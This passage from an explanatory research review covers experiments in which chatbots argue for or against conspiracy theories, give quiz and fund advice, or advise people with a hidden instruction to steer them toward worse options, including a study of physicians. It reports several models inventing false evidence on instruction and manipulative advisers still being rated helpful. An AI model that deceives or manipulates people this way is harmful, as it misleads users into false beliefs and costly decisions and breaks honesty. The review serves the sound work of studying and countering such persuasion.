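The closest later test comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They ran four online experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, chosen at random, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

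The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The fourth used leading models from four companies. Belief changed by these average amounts, in points:

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
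| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

(The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly did not argue for the theories at all.)

Apart from the model told to be accurate, neither arguing for a theory nor arguing against it consistently moved people more. In the first two experiments, the difference between the two was well within chance. Although the averages were similar, 16% of the people in the first experiment who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory tended to make many people slightly more open to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to largely abandon it. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment.

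This is close to the test that the headline experiment lacked, because people started near the middle of the scale and could move about as far in either direction. Most of the apparent advantage for deception disappeared. The average starting belief in the first experiment was 55, which left slightly less room to move up than down. Correcting for that would give the false side a small lead in that experiment, with belief moving 30% of the available room, against 22% for the true side.

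The chatbots also wrote much more than the headline explanations did, about 800 to 2,600 words per conversation compared with a sentence or two, and people could raise objections and get an answer. No group saw only a verdict, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of an AI taking a side. The participants had also picked theories they already half believed, and someone who dismisses a theory from the start may be much harder to persuade.

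The extra argument in a five-minute conversation with GPT-4o didn't obviously make it more persuasive. Converted to a 100-point scale, the deceptive explanations moved ratings of false headlines by about 17 points and true ones by about 24, which is more than the conversation did. The comparison is loose because the figures for headlines count movement in either direction, and because people probably hold a theory they have thought about more firmly than an opinion about a headline they have just read.

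The conversations also bear on the suggestion by Danry and colleagues that deceptive explanations persuade because they are novel. In the first experiment, participants said they got more new information from the model that argued for the theory (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale), and they rated its arguments as stronger. Yet it had no detectable lead in changing beliefs. (A pooled analysis of all four experiments gives the better ratings to the model arguing against the theory, which contradicts the paper's own discussion, so the ratings are less certain than the changes in belief.)

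Trust in AI was again one of the best predictors of how much people's beliefs changed. Costello and colleagues measured trust before the conversation, which the headline study did not do, and found that more trusting people changed their beliefs more, in either direction. Frequent users of AI were more resistant.

The conversations changed what people were willing to post much less evenly than what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after talking with an AI. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share of supportive posts rose by about 9 points, just short of statistical significance. Gemini's arguments for a theory had no detectable effect on that share.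 Participants were only stating intentions, but the results are a reason not to assume that everyone an AI misleads will spread the falsehood.

### Quiz answers and investments

In two other experiments, an AI argued for right and wrong answers while participants had money at stake. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned more for correct answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a human or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The researchers paid the human persuaders for success. A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and partly different questions.

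People chose Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Both rates are best compared with the results of people who took the quiz alone. They already got 70% of the questions right, so the gap between 89% and 46% doesn't show that the truth was almost twice as persuasive.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, applied the same logic to investments. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome, but the fees made it hard to tell which. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted one of the funds, chosen at random. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 64% of people chose the better fund without advice, compared with 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

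The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures. They show how far the AI moved people toward 100% or 0% correct, as a share of the largest possible change in that direction.

| AI adviser | Correct without advice | AI argued for right answer | AI argued for wrong answer | Share of room, right answer | Share of room, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | 70% | 82% | 55% | 41% | 22% |
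| DeepSeek v3, quiz | 75% | 84% | 58% | 34% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, funds | 64% | 87% | 34% | 65% | 46% |

(The 82% for Claude should equal the 89% of cases in which people took its correct advice. The forecasting questions in the quiz may explain the gap.)

As with headlines, which kind of argument had the larger effect depends on the measure. In every row, arguments for the wrong answer had the larger effect in percentage points, but arguments for the right answer had the larger effect as a share of the change that was possible. By odds, the two are close for Claude, whose arguments for the right answer roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer and whose arguments for the wrong answer roughly halved them. The bad advice did harm by any of these measures. Quiz takers who followed it gave up money, so they weren't just humoring the researchers.

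The quiz also gives some evidence on repeated use, which the headline experiment didn't examine. The share of people who followed Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question when it argued for wrong answers, but didn't fall significantly when it argued for right ones. Liu and colleagues also looked at people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while the AI argued against it. These people afterwards followed Claude 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. Stubborn people who resist every argument could account for some of that gap, but there was no such gap with human persuaders. People seem to become warier of an AI once they catch it in an error, at least during a ten-question quiz where they have some chance of knowing the answers.

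### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested AI advisers that were instructed to mislead, rather than ones that simply gave wrong verdicts. They asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser was designed to help. A second had a hidden instruction to promote one of the worse options, and a third had the same instruction plus a set of psychological tactics.

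In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the second adviser, 60% with the third and 28% with the helpful one. (The preprint's abstract gives 62% for the second adviser and 36% for the helpful one, without explanation.) In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42% with both the second and third advisers and 13% with the helpful one. The tactics therefore added little or nothing to the effect of the hidden aim.

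*PNAS* published the study in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a commentary on that version, describes the hidden instruction as a scoring system that awarded 100 points if the user chose the target option, 50 if they chose another bad option and none if they chose the best.

In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called the second adviser helpful and 79% the third, compared with 98% for the first, which was trying to help. But 13% mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked when they had the second adviser, and 29% did with the third, while nobody did with the first. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice.

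Expertise may not help much either. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 225 physicians worked through anonymized intensive-care cases in their own field. The same model steered each of them toward correct options in one condition and harmful ones in the other. Harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. These effects are much larger than any in the headline study, but the AI had a whole conversation to steer the physicians, who had no reason to expect sabotage.

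The two studies show that people who find an AI helpful, or who know the subject well, can still follow it to a bad answer. Neither shows that deception is more persuasive than honesty, because Sabour and colleagues compared an adviser that promoted a particular option with one that had no option to promote, and the abstract of the physician study reports no decisions made without AI.

### Helping people notice errors

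In their 2025 paper, Danry and colleagues propose three kinds of measures, none of which their experiment tested. They say schools and platforms should teach people to recognize invalid arguments, interfaces should ask questions instead of giving answers, and developers should have a duty to prevent deceptive explanations.

The case for teaching logic rests partly on Danry and colleagues' shaky finding that invalid explanations were less persuasive. Logic training also has a more basic limit. It could help a reader see that a bus tour doesn't prove an "Abort-a-Palooza" exists, but it can't help them determine whether the bus tour happened.

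Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested the idea of asking questions in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. They had 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically sound. In one condition, the AI turned the relevant information into a question and left people to work out whether the conclusion followed. People spotted more flawed statements with the questions than with ordinary explanations or no help. But the AI was always right, and questions can also lead people toward a wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that questions can make a reliable AI more useful, but not whether they protect people against an unreliable one.

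Disclosure is an easier remedy, but it failed in the fund experiment. Greubel and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot was their bank's and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice, yet the chatbot steered them just as effectively.

Another option is to show how confident the AI is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave university students hard visual puzzles with an AI that was wrong on four out of ten. When the AI was wrong, students who saw its answer with a written explanation rejected that answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time. Students who saw the AI's probabilities for each possible answer did so 37.5% of the time.

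This is only tentative evidence for replacing written explanations with probabilities. Each group had only 20 students, so the rates amount to about 13 and 30 successes out of 80. The overall test across the four groups with AI help fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, which may have failed on different puzzles.

In the same paper, the order reversed on written logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Students corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors with explanations, 35.0% with probabilities and 27.5% with the answer alone. With explanations, they also got 72.5% of the problems right, more than the AI's own 60%. (The paper prints the same test statistic for error correction and for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.) Showing probabilities can help people catch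 only the errors that the AI rates as uncertain, and Cohen and colleagues note that the model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers on these problems.

The difference between the two tasks makes sense if explanations help when people can check them. An LSAT problem contains everything you need to solve it, so you can compare the explanation with the text and see where it goes wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI, is consistent with this. It reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

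Unlike an LSAT problem, a headline doesn't contain the facts needed to check it. That might explain why explanations helped people when the AI's LSAT answers were wrong but hurt them when its verdicts on news were wrong. It also suggests that explanations should link to sources readers can open. The headline experiment didn't include such links, and it's unclear whether people would open them.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty may have little effect by itself. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people in three groups made decisions with an AI that explained its uncertainty, explained its verdict or gave no explanation. The groups were equally confident and reported relying on the AI to about the same degree.

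### Changing the model

The strongest evidence supports changing what the AI will argue. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing for a conspiracy theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at 11.0. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were plainly false dropped from 23% to 6%.

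Part of the improvement came from the model failing to argue its assigned side. This happened in about 15% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, and in those, belief fell by 14 points on average. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. It could still select suggestive facts and omit the context, so requiring each sentence to be accurate doesn't guarantee an accurate conclusion. Teaching people to ask whether the facts support the conclusion could help here, if someone shows that the teaching works.

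An operator who wants to mislead people won't add an instruction to be accurate, so the restraint has to come from the developer. GPT-5.2's results show that this is possible. Even when explicitly allowed to invent evidence, it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others. Among people assigned to hear the case for their theory, belief in it fell by 14 points. Under the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, and 41% to 89% of their supporting claims were false.

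Unlike GPT-3 in the headline study, a model that behaved like GPT-5.2 would probably refuse or contradict many requests to justify a false verdict, which would hinder a propagandist. But it could still misjudge a headline and justify its mistake. Developers can protect against such mistakes only by building a model that makes fewer of them.

Correction can undo some of the harm. When a second chatbot rebutted the false claims from the first experiment's conversations, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the researchers had first told participants that the AI may have used false information, and the second chatbot had a full transcript. The correction also came within minutes. Someone who gets a wrong verdict from an AI fact-checker usually doesn't know it needs correcting.
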